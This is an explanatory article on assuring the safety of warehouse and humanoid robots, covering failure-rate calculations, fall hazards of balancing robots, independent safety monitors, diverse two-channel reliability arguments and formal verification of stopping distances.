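Level d is a rate of equipment failures, and many of those failures injure nobody. The calculation above spreads them over all 8,760 hours in a year, but the robot works only 4,000 of those hours, so the rate per working hour is about 430 per billion. On average, somebody steps into the robot's path within ten working hours of a failure, and one failed stop in ten causes a serious injury. If the company repairs the robot after the first failed stop, hardware failures cause about 43 serious injuries per billion working hours, which is about 4% of the company's limit of one per million.

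Now suppose that one in every thousand people who step into the robot's path comes out from between racks only 0.8 metres ahead. This happens 100 times per million working hours, and the robot hits the person each time. If one collision in ten causes a serious injury, there are 10 serious injuries per million hours, which is ten times the limit and more than 200 times the number caused by all the hardware failures. The stop function would still be at level d, because every part of it works.

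Also, only some of the figures behind level d come from direct measurement. A manufacturer can measure how long contactors last, because a test bench that switches a batch of them once a second reaches 1.3 million cycles in 15 days. Nobody has measured the rate of dangerous failures for the whole stop function. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the company would need about 7 million working hours without a dangerous failure, which would take its hundred robots more than 17 years.

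The calculation avoids that wait by making assumptions. A draft ISO technical report on such calculations uses constant failure rates, and users are responsible for checking that these suit their system. For contactors, a constant rate is a reasonable assumption only if they are replaced on time.

Some component data may overstate failure rates. Analog Devices' *Conservatism in Safety* criticises SN29500, a widely used source of failure rates, for mixing random failures with systematic ones. It adds that nobody seems to know how conservative the SN29500 figures are. Some sources put them at the 99% confidence level, which would make them about ten times higher than a best estimate. Correcting for this would barely change the number of injuries expected from the warehouse robot, because hardware failures account for so few of them.

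### Does careful development keep design errors rare?

A systematic failure such as the mistake about the racks has no single rate, because it might injure nobody in a warehouse with wide aisles and several people a year in a crowded one. The standards therefore call for a disciplined development process instead of a measured rate. According to Analog Devices, that process includes choosing suitable components, using them within their specifications, giving designers complete documentation and protecting the circuits from electrical interference. At higher levels, reviews and testing must be more thorough, and the people who do them must be more independent.

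This process is meant to make systematic failures about as rare as random ones at the same level, but it is much less certain that it does. To find out, someone would have to compare the rate of dangerous systematic failures per operating hour in products developed at different levels. Such data are hard to get, and the strictest levels would need the most hours. A single design would have to run for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit for level e.

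Careful development very probably reduces errors, since reviewers and testers find many of them before delivery. A level e process also plausibly leaves fewer errors than a level c process. But the claim that a level d process keeps systematic failures below one per million hours is still a judgement.

The Analog Devices blog post began with data showing that injuries and deaths from robots were falling while the number of robots was rising. That is encouraging, but fences and better training could have produced the same trend. We can also learn little from the data about robots without fences.

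### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Designers of industrial arms start each hazard analysis from ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which lists hazards to consider and protections to provide. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete installation. The 2025 edition incorporates guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, previously published separately, and states more explicitly how reliable the safety functions have to be.

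The first part now allows an arm to work without a fence. In February 2026 Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a certification for fenceless use of an arm that moves at up to 10 metres per second, detects objects around it and has all its safety functions at level d. The company that installs the arm still has to analyse the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings, because an arm that is safe when empty may be dangerous when holding a sheet of metal.

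Humanoids do not fit this framework well. ZDNet Korea reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, distinguishes robots that stay upright without power from "dynamically stable" ones that have to keep balancing. Cutting power to a balancing robot may cause the injury that the stop was supposed to prevent.

Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall can release about 1,100 joules. Walking into somebody at 1.5 metres per second would involve about 145 joules. If stopping the robot to prevent that collision made it fall, the impact could have up to eight times the energy. The robot could also land on a person 1.3 metres away, whereas the wheeled warehouse robot would have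 stopped before reaching them.

Agility ran into this problem with an earlier Digit. In Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company recounts how it connected the robot to an external safety controller. When communication between the two broke down, the robot fell. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a "category 1" stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a controlled halt. (Stop categories describe how the power goes off and are unrelated to the channel categories of ISO 13849-1.)

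The new controller's safety functions meet level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, but Agility still kept every Digit in the field behind barriers. Level d describes how reliably the safety functions work, so meeting it does not show that a robot without barriers would be safe to stand beside.

When the wheeled robot loses power, its brakes come on. A two-legged robot can make a controlled stop only if its battery, motors, balance sensors and balancing software keep working. Suppose a humanoid has 12 leg motors, each with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, and the failure of any one would topple it. Together, the motors would have about 14 dangerous failures per million hours, which meets only level a. Duplicating every motor would add weight, which would make a fall worse.

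The best solution is to give the robot a posture in which losing power does no harm, such as sitting or kneeling, where it has little distance left to fall. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, uses sensors and artificial intelligence to detect people nearby and can respond by stopping or sitting down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner.

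Kneeling also shortens the time in which a motor failure could make the robot fall near a person. If someone approaches every ten hours and the robot takes three seconds to kneel, it is standing near a person for 1/12,000 of the time. The 14 motor failures per million hours would then cause about one fall near a person per billion hours.

That estimate assumes that getting down doesn't make a motor fail, and that the robot always detects the person. If it doesn't detect her, it stays standing and keeps working beside her. The design's safety therefore depends much less on the leg motors and much more on the system that detects people.

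If a knee joint stops responding on the 80-kilogram humanoid made by Neura Robotics, a German company, the robot tries to recover its balance and otherwise collapses onto itself, the company's founder David Reger told reporters, according to Mint. Collapsing needs less warning than kneeling, but the remaining joints have to work well enough to steer the collapse. Dexmate, a Californian company, removes the hazard by design, putting its robots on wheeled bases instead of legs, with the battery and electronics at the bottom.

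ISO 25785-1, an international standard for balancing robots, is in committee review and still faces a vote among 89 member countries, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Work on it was approved in May 2025, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the standard will cover any industrial mobile robot that may fall over when it loses power, including four-legged ones.

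Agility plans to give its first customers access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, about a year before the standard is due. Those customers will have little operating experience to rely on. Claims Journal reports that Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if no serious injuries occurred in that time, the record would support only a claim of fewer than 46 serious injuries per million hours, and earlier models logged those hours behind barriers.

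### Hazards that nobody listed

The main weakness of design analysis is that it covers only the hazards someone thought of. An overlooked hazard gets no safety function or performance level, and the calculation doesn't reveal the omission. Engineers can even create such a hazard while adding protection, as Agility did with its external controller. The company writes that the falls brought "new risks not previously accounted for".

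The problem is worse for robots that work in varied surroundings. The National Academies warn that such machines will meet new kinds of objects even within the conditions they were designed for. Software meant to recognise unfamiliar objects will miss some of them.

Engineers reply that a protection can work against causes they never foresaw. The warehouse scanner stops the robot for anything in its beam, even if no designer anticipated it. A slower, lighter or weaker robot does less damage in almost any accident. Mint reports that Brad Porter, head of robot maker Cobot, makes this case for his company's wheeled robots, which move at walking speed and have a limited grip.

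This reply works well for hazards that come from speed and force, but less well when the protective action is itself hazardous, such as when a humanoid falls because it stops or a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane.

Engineers can also reduce the effect of unforeseen hazards by first deploying robots in places they understand. Agility Robotics started with factories and warehouses because it could make assumptions about the people and spaces there and then check them. Monitoring after delivery can reveal hazards that the analysis missed. Negri, for example, wants an investigation within 24 hours whenever a safety indicator worsens by more than 5%. Engineers who take either approach accept that their first list of hazards will be incomplete, but monitoring may reveal a missing hazard only after it has hurt somebody.

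Engineers can roughly estimate how many hazards they have not yet found. Suppose two teams analyse the warehouse robot separately. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first team has found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%. If it has also found 80% of all the hazards, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, which leaves four that nobody has found.

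The estimate is too low if the teams miss the same hazards, which is likely when they have the same training and use the same checklists. If both assume that workers keep their feet on the floor, neither will list the case of the woman on the shelf, and the estimate will not account for it either.

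## How much safety does an independent monitor add?

Because design analysis misses some hazards, engineers often back up the main controller with a simpler monitor that can override it, like the warehouse robot's scanner and safety controller. This arrangement has several names. A Simplex architecture switches from a complex controller to a simple, well-understood one when the robot gets close to danger. A doer/checker design divides the work the same way, and a fallback takes over when the checker rejects a command. Aerospace engineers usually call the arrangement runtime assurance.

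Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that when engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, another component, such as a guard that runs strongly assured checks during operation, must generally compensate. They liken the alternative, adjusting an AI model until it seems safe, to letting the fox guard the henhouse.

### Acting in time

A monitor has to detect the danger, decide to intervene, take control from the main controller and start a fallback that leads to a safe state. The robot keeps moving throughout, so the monitor must intervene while the fallback can still prevent the harm. For the warehouse robot, the scanner's trigger distance must be at least the sum of three distances:

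- how far the robot travels during detection, decision and switching
- how far it travels while braking
- how far the person walks towards it in the meantime.

In the earlier example the worker froze, so 1.05 metres was enough. But the robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, so if she had kept walking towards it at 1 metre per second, the scanner would have had to trigger at 2.25 metres. With the actual limit of 1.3 metres, she and the robot would have collided while it was still moving at almost 1 metre per second.

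The calculation has to use the slowest possible reaction, allowing for a person who appears just after the beam has swept past. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that timing a program on real hardware reveals only the slowest run observed. Analysts can instead calculate an upper limit from models of the program and the processor. This limit is safe if the models are right, but it may be far too pessimistic for a modern chip. Burns and Littlewood therefore propose a second channel (a complete path from input to action) that runs only the critical calculations, on a fixed schedule. Its slowest response is much easier to calculate.

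A monitor must detect hazards earlier when the robot's fallback is slow. If a humanoid takes three seconds to kneel and a person approaches at 1.5 metres per second, its sensors must detect her at least 4.5 metres away. If she comes around a corner closer than that, even a flawless monitor can't get the robot to kneel before she reaches it.

### Why the failure probabilities do not multiply

Suppose the learned controller fails to stop for one in every 1,000 people who step into the robot's path, and the monitor also fails for one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail together. This is correct only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller fails.

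But some demands are harder than others. Suppose one in 100 of the people who step into the path is crouching in a dim aisle, half hidden by a pallet. Each channel misses one in ten of these hidden people and never misses anyone else, so each still fails for one in 1,000 people overall. Even if the channels miss hidden people independently of each other, both miss one in 100 of them, or one in 10,000 of everyone who steps into the path. That is 100 times as many as multiplying the two overall failure rates would give. If both channels always missed the same people, the monitor would add no safety.

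*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula. The probability that both channels fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance, which is positive when the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In the example, the covariance accounts for 99% of the joint failures, but in practice an assessor can rarely measure it.

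Software developers once hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write the same program. The system would run the versions side by side and use the majority's output, so a mistake in one version would be overridden by the others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

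Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

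About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so different training did not prevent them.

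The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem, so the factor of ten may not carry over to other software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs that AI systems from several companies wrote in three programming languages.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27, by students | 48, by AI coding agents |
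| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but it would have fallen below one if the programs had failed independently. More than half of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, an outlier that voting easily removes. Voting could not remove a geometrical mistake that many of the programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

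Testing can't easily establish that two channels are independent either. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that vote once a second and each fail once in a million runs. The chance that the vote goes wrong within an hour is about one in 100 million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they aren't. To rule out the higher figure, testers would have to show that pairs of programs almost never fail together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system for the same low failure rate.

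### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoided the covariance by making a different kind of claim about the simpler channel, that it might have no design faults at all. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose safety assessment one of them worked on in the early 1990s. Sizewell B has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could credibly claim that it was free of faults, and it was only required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults.

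Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain of this, so the assessor states a probability that the channel is imperfect. Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Suppose for now that the assessor knows both the probability p<sub>A</sub> that A fails on a random demand and the probability p<sub>B</sub> that B is imperfect. The proof takes three steps:

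1. The system fails only if both channels fail. Because a perfect B never fails, the probability of this is at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. That probability equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
3. A flaw somewhere in B says nothing about whether the next demand is one on which A fails. The first factor is therefore just p<sub>A</sub>, and the system's probability of failure on demand is at most p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

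The third step would not work with "B fails" in place of "B is imperfect". If B fails on a particular demand, that demand is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail too. Imperfection is a property of B's design and is the same on every demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, compare A's failure on a demand and B's imperfection to drawing balls from separate urns, one containing all the demands that could occur and the other all the programs that B's developers could have written.

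If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. This bound is cautious because it assumes an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Littlewood and Rushby use 1 in 100 as an illustration, and they deliberately chose a high figure because nobody had experience estimating such probabilities. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple channel supported by strong evidence, such as a mathematical proof that its program meets its specification.

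For the warehouse company, one in 100,000 is ten times better than the one in 10,000 it needs, so the bound allows 0.1 serious injuries per million hours instead of one. The 0.1 is an average over two possibilities, and no actual fleet would be expected to have that rate. Either the monitor's design is perfect and design faults cause no injuries, or it is flawed and there could be up to ten serious injuries per million hours in every robot with the same monitor. The company will not know which is true until something goes wrong.

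A claim of perfection also has an advantage over a measured failure rate, because it can stay valid when conditions change. If the company moves its racks or changes the mix of goods, hard demands may become more common and p<sub>A</sub> may rise. The company also has to estimate p<sub>A</sub> again after each update to the learned controller. A perfect monitor stays perfect through these changes, as long as the new conditions stay within those for which the assessor judged it. However, a single design failure in testing disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then have the developers replace the whole channel. Their analysis leaves out wear and breakdown, so the company still has to add the hardware failures it calculated from component data.

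### Mistakes and sensors that both channels share

A claim that the warehouse robot's monitor is perfect has to cover the whole channel, including the scanner, the brakes and the requirements they were designed to meet. The monitor's program seems a good candidate for perfection because it only compares a distance with a limit. But even if the program had no bugs, the monitor would miss a worker leaning out from a shelf above the scanner's beam.

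In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers moved fuel between the tanks. The healthier one was supposed to be in charge, but it had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

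The designers were wrong about how to judge the fuel computers' health, and this mistake affected both the computers and their backup alarm. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. More generally, they want designers to take the monitored property from the safety case for the whole machine, because copying it from the main controller's specification would also copy any mistake in it into the monitor.

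In aviation, mistakes in safety requirements matter more than programming errors. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all failures of modern aircraft to requirements that did not address the hazards, rather than to software that failed to meet its requirements. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle of the airflow.

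A shared sensor can make two channels fail together even if their programs have nothing in common. If the warehouse robot's network and its safety controller both relied on the same laser scanner, a scratch on the scanner's window could blind both. Separate scanners of the same model could still both miss a person wearing black trousers. A camera for the network and a laser scanner for the safety controller would be better, though stacked boxes can hide a person from both sensors.

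Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for everything that could defeat both channels at once, which makes the bound approximately C + p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, which doubles the result of their example to one failure in 50,000 demands. For the warehouse robot, other values of C would give the following:

| Chance per demand of a failure that defeats both channels | Bound on system failure per demand | Serious injuries per million working hours |
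|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 10 |

The last row is the earlier case of people stepping out from between racks, where neither channel can stop the robot in time. Making the monitor ten times more likely to be perfect would reduce the injuries by less than 1%, but slowing the robot near the racks would prevent most of them.

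### When doubts about one channel spread to the other

The proof assumes that the assessor knows p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>. In practice she has to estimate both, and the same doubt may affect both estimates. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that the developers misunderstood how people move around warehouses. If they did, the learned controller fails on one demand in 100 and the monitor has a 1 in 10 chance of being imperfect, which multiply to 1 in 1,000. If they didn't, the controller never fails and the monitor is perfect. The right answer is therefore 10% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying her average estimates, which are again 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, gives 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low.

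Littlewood and Rushby address this by making C large enough to cover such doubts, and they argue that no other source of linked doubt is justified. A larger C limits how reliable anyone can claim the system is. British guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends claiming a probability of common-cause failure no lower than 1 in 100,000. With that value in the formula, the claimed failure probability for the whole system cannot be lower either, however good the two channels are. Burns and Littlewood are more optimistic about missed deadlines. They argue that an assessor's doubts about the two channels can be independent if she judges one by measurement and the other by calculation, provided the deadlines themselves are right.

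*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a method that does not require the assessor to say how her doubts are linked. She multiplies the upper bounds she claims for p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, and adds her doubts about those claims. If she is 95% confident that p<sub>A</sub> is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p<sub>B</sub> is too, she can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. For pairs in which she cannot claim perfection for either channel, Littlewood and Povyakalo have a separate method that starts from her probability that the failures are "not worse than independence".

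The remaining 15% matters a lot, because the system could be very unreliable in those cases. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the assessor is 95% confident that p<sub>A</sub> is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that p<sub>B</sub> is below 1 in 100. If she says nothing about the other 5%, the system's average probability of failure could be as high as about 1 in 20. If she is also certain that p<sub>A</sub> is at most 1 in 1,000 and p<sub>B</sub> at most 1 in 10, that maximum falls to about 1 in 190,000. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the two upper limits, so she needs very good reasons to be certain of them.

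Zhao and colleagues also point out that a long record without failures may mean that the monitor is perfect, or only that it fails extremely rarely. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successes would not increase confidence that it is perfect. They therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below a tiny value ε, chosen so that a failure is unlikely over the life of the whole fleet. The bound becomes ε × (1 − p<sub>B</sub>) + p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>, where p<sub>B</sub> is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect.

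For a reactor that needs its protection system about 100 times in 50 years, ε can be about 1 in 10,000. The warehouse company's hundred robots face about 40,000 demands a year, so the company would need an ε of about 1 in 40 million to have a 99% chance of no failures in ten years.

Testing can support a claim of quasi-perfection, but only slowly. In one illustration, based loosely on Knight and Leveson's results, Zhao and colleagues start with a 22% chance that the channel is perfect and set ε at one in a million. The bound on the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect starts at 78%. After 100,000 failure-free demands it is still 74%, and after 10 million it is 0.014%. If the starting chance of perfection is 90%, 100,000 failure-free demands lower the bound from 10% to 2.5%.

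### When a false alarm is dangerous

A second channel that can stop the robot can also stop it unnecessarily. The theorem covers only failures to act, so designers have to analyse false alarms separately. An unnecessary stop usually delays a wheeled warehouse robot by a few seconds, but it can be much worse for a machine that cannot easily reach a safe state.

In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby trace the blank displays to a monitor that checked whether the aircraft's data were physically plausible. Its designers had assumed that the aircraft would never roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so the monitor classified higher readings as a data connection fault and triggered a reset. The readings were correct and the monitor worked as specified,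 so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the failure. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for that system.

A balancing robot could have the same problem. Suppose a humanoid's monitor orders one unnecessary emergency stop every 100 working hours, and the robot falls in one stop out of 100. These false alarms would cause 100 falls per million hours. If somebody is within reach in one fall out of ten, and one in ten of those people is seriously injured, they would cause one serious injury per million hours. That would use up the warehouse company's entire allowance even if the monitor never missed a real danger.

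A more cautious monitor can therefore make the robot less safe. If a longer trigger distance doubled the number of false alarms, it would add one serious injury per million hours, so it would be worthwhile only if the earlier stops prevented more than one over the same period. Designers have to compare missed dangers and needless stops by the injuries they cause, because one can do far more harm than the other.

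Littlewood and Rushby estimate that when a false alarm is harmful, the probability that the monitor is capable of giving one may have to be as low as one in a million. Testing can relax this requirement if it shows that even a flawed monitor would rarely give false alarms. Making false alarms less harmful is often easier. A wheeled robot could slow to 0.75 metres per second when someone comes within 2.25 metres, and stop only if they come closer. At that speed it needs 0.34 metres to stop, and a false alarm at the outer limit only delays a delivery. A humanoid could slow down and widen its stance before it kneels, but it has to keep its balance while doing so. The parts that keep it upright then belong to the fallback and need the same scrutiny as the monitor.

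## What can a mathematical proof establish about a robot?

Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a second channel depends on how likely the channel's design is to be perfect, and formal verification can provide some of the strongest evidence that it is. A test rig can put a dummy leg in front of the warehouse robot 30,000 times, but a proof covers every combination of distance, speed and timing in the model. The proof covers nothing outside the model, so its value depends on how closely the model matches the real robot, floor and people.

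### The protective separation distance

For the warehouse robot, the most important property is that it stops before a person can touch it. This requires a gap that standards call the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes it as the shortest distance allowed between any of the robot's dangerous moving parts and any person in the shared workspace.

The formula, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* sets out in full, takes the three distances that the scanner's trigger distance had to cover and adds three allowances:

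S = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>r</sub> + Z<sub>d</sub>

S<sub>h</sub> is the distance the person approaches, S<sub>r</sub> the distance the robot travels while reacting and S<sub>s</sub> its braking distance. C allows for reach, because a hand can be well ahead of the legs that the scanner detects, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the formula from a separate technical specification into a binding annex, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

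Suppose the company has fitted stronger brakes and a faster safety controller. The robot now reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.4 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second. It does not measure how fast people walk, so the designer assumes 1.6 metres per second, the value that *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives for this case.

- The person walks for 0.5 seconds and covers 0.8 metres.
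- The robot covers 0.15 metres while reacting.
- It covers another 0.3 metres while braking, at an average of 0.75 metres per second.

The total is 1.25 metres before allowances. If the designer allows 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm and 0.1 metres for measurement errors, the scanner has to trigger at 2.2 metres. With the old brakes and controller, the robot would have needed 2.97 metres before allowances.

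The calculation is only simple arithmetic, but it depends on a long list of assumptions:

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| The person approaches at no more than 1.6 metres per second | She runs |
| The scanner detects her as soon as she is close enough | She leans out above the beam |
| She is still outside the trigger distance when she comes into view | She steps out from between racks 0.8 metres ahead |
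| She reaches no farther than the allowance | She is carrying a pole |
| Position errors stay within the allowance | A knock shifts the scanner on its bracket |
| The robot drives at no more than 1.5 metres per second and does not speed up while reacting | The learned controller happens to be accelerating |
| The safety controller reacts within 0.1 seconds | Another task delays its program |
| The brakes stop the robot within 0.4 seconds | The floor is dusty, or the load is too heavy |
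| The robot stays still afterwards and is harmless when still | It restarts too early, or the arm drops its box |

Someone running at 4 metres per second breaks only the first assumption. The scanner detects her at 1.25 metres, the controller reacts on time and the brakes work, but she reaches the robot after 0.23 seconds, while it is still moving at 1 metre per second. The robot would need to detect her at 2.45 metres, excluding allowances, to stop in time.

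### Theorem proving

The calculation covers one robot driving straight at one person. Engineers have three main methods for extending it to curved paths, repeated decisions and changing speeds:

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | The controller's rules, equations of motion and a property to prove | A proof for all permitted speeds, delays and braking forces, or a step that the prover could not complete |
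| Reachable sets | Current positions, speed limits and the robot's planned motion | The regions that the robot and the person could occupy until the robot has stopped, and whether they overlap |
| Control barrier function | A formula for the safety margin and a model of how the robot responds to commands | A limit on the next command |

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, applied theorem proving to a wheeled robot that drives along curves among moving obstacles. They modeled the robot as a hybrid program, which combines software decisions with differential equations for motion. In each cycle, the controller may brake, keep the robot still if it has already stopped, or accelerate it along a new curve if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. Obstacles may move in any direction and change course at any time,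 but their speed never exceeds a limit V.

The proof establishes a property called passive safety, which means that the robot never touches an obstacle while it is moving. A person can still walk into a robot that has stopped.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. While the robot moves at speed v, its distance from every obstacle must exceed

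v²/(2b) + Vv/b

where b is its braking deceleration. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can approach in the meantime. A robot at rest meets the condition. When a moving robot brakes, the required distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap does, so the condition continues to hold. Before the robot accelerates, the controller has to check that the condition will still hold when it next gets to decide. If A is the greatest acceleration and ε is the longest time between decisions, the distance d to the obstacle must satisfy

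d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The warehouse robot can brake at 3.75 metres per second squared, which is the value of b. If A is zero, the formula gives 1.25 metres, the same as before. If the learned controller could still be accelerating at 1 metre per second squared during the 0.1 seconds of reaction time, the formula gives 1.34 metres. The earlier calculation left out those 9 centimetres because it assumed a constant speed during the reaction time.

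Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover called KeYmaera, which completed 85% of the proof steps automatically, but they had to supply the invariants themselves. The proof represents speeds, delays and braking forces as symbols, so nobody has to redo it when a company changes the brakes. They also proved that the robot can reach a destination, which matters because a robot that never moves would also meet this definition of safety.

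Passive safety allows a robot to stop right in front of somebody who has no time to avoid it, so the same work includes a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which leaves the obstacle room to stop as well. If a walker needs half a second to notice the robot and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, this adds 1.44 metres to the required distance. The prover can establish either property, but people have to choose which one the warehouse needs.

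### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position something could occupy within a given time. After half a second, the walking person could be anywhere in a circle of radius 0.8 metres. The robot stays on its path until it stops, so its reachable set is a strip 0.45 metres long. If it is heading straight for her, the two sets touch when she is 1.25 metres away. If it will pass 1 metre to her side, they never touch (leaving out body widths and allowances), so the robot can keep driving, whereas a rule based on distance alone would have stopped it.

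Computers usually can't calculate these sets exactly, so they calculate slightly larger ones. The larger sets can cause an unnecessary stop but do not miss a possible collision.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a system for robot arms that uses this check. In every control cycle, the shield adds a complete stop to the end of the next small step of the intended movement. If the arm's set and the person's set do not overlap at any point in that sequence, the arm takes the step. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check. The arm starts at rest, so it always has a verified way to stop.

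To measure how much work the arm could still do, they recorded six people doing five tasks beside a stationary arm, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated how much of its programmed movement the arm would have completed under different rules:

| Rule | Share of movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Stop only when the reachable sets overlap | 59.2% |
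| Slow down enough that any contact stays below the injury limits | 92.6% |

The people in the recordings weren't reacting to a moving arm, but a trial with one gave similar results, 55.9% for the second rule and 93.7% for the third. A less restrictive rule can also help safety, because a company with a fixed stopping zone might be tempted to switch it off to get work done.

The third rule requires more assumptions, including that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. It also requires an energy limit for each part of the body. For a blunt contact, Thumm and colleagues use 1.6 joules for the chest and 0.11 joules for the face.

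Methods for robot arms often depend on the particular machine. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes one that calculates reachable sets for each joint in advance and combines them while the arm runs. This works because an arm is a chain of rigid links whose joints have known limits. A different type of robot would need its own sets.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function keeps track of a safety margin, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Suppose the robot's state x changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Then h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available command satisfies

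∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. On the right, α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

For the warehouse robot, the invariant from the ground-robot proof provides a suitable margin:

h = d − v²/(2b) − Vv/b

In the worst case, the person walks straight at the robot at speed V. If the robot's acceleration is a, the margin then changes at a rate of −(v + V)(1 + a/b). Choosing α(h) = γh and solving for a gives the limit on the next command:

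a ≤ b(γh/(v + V) − 1)

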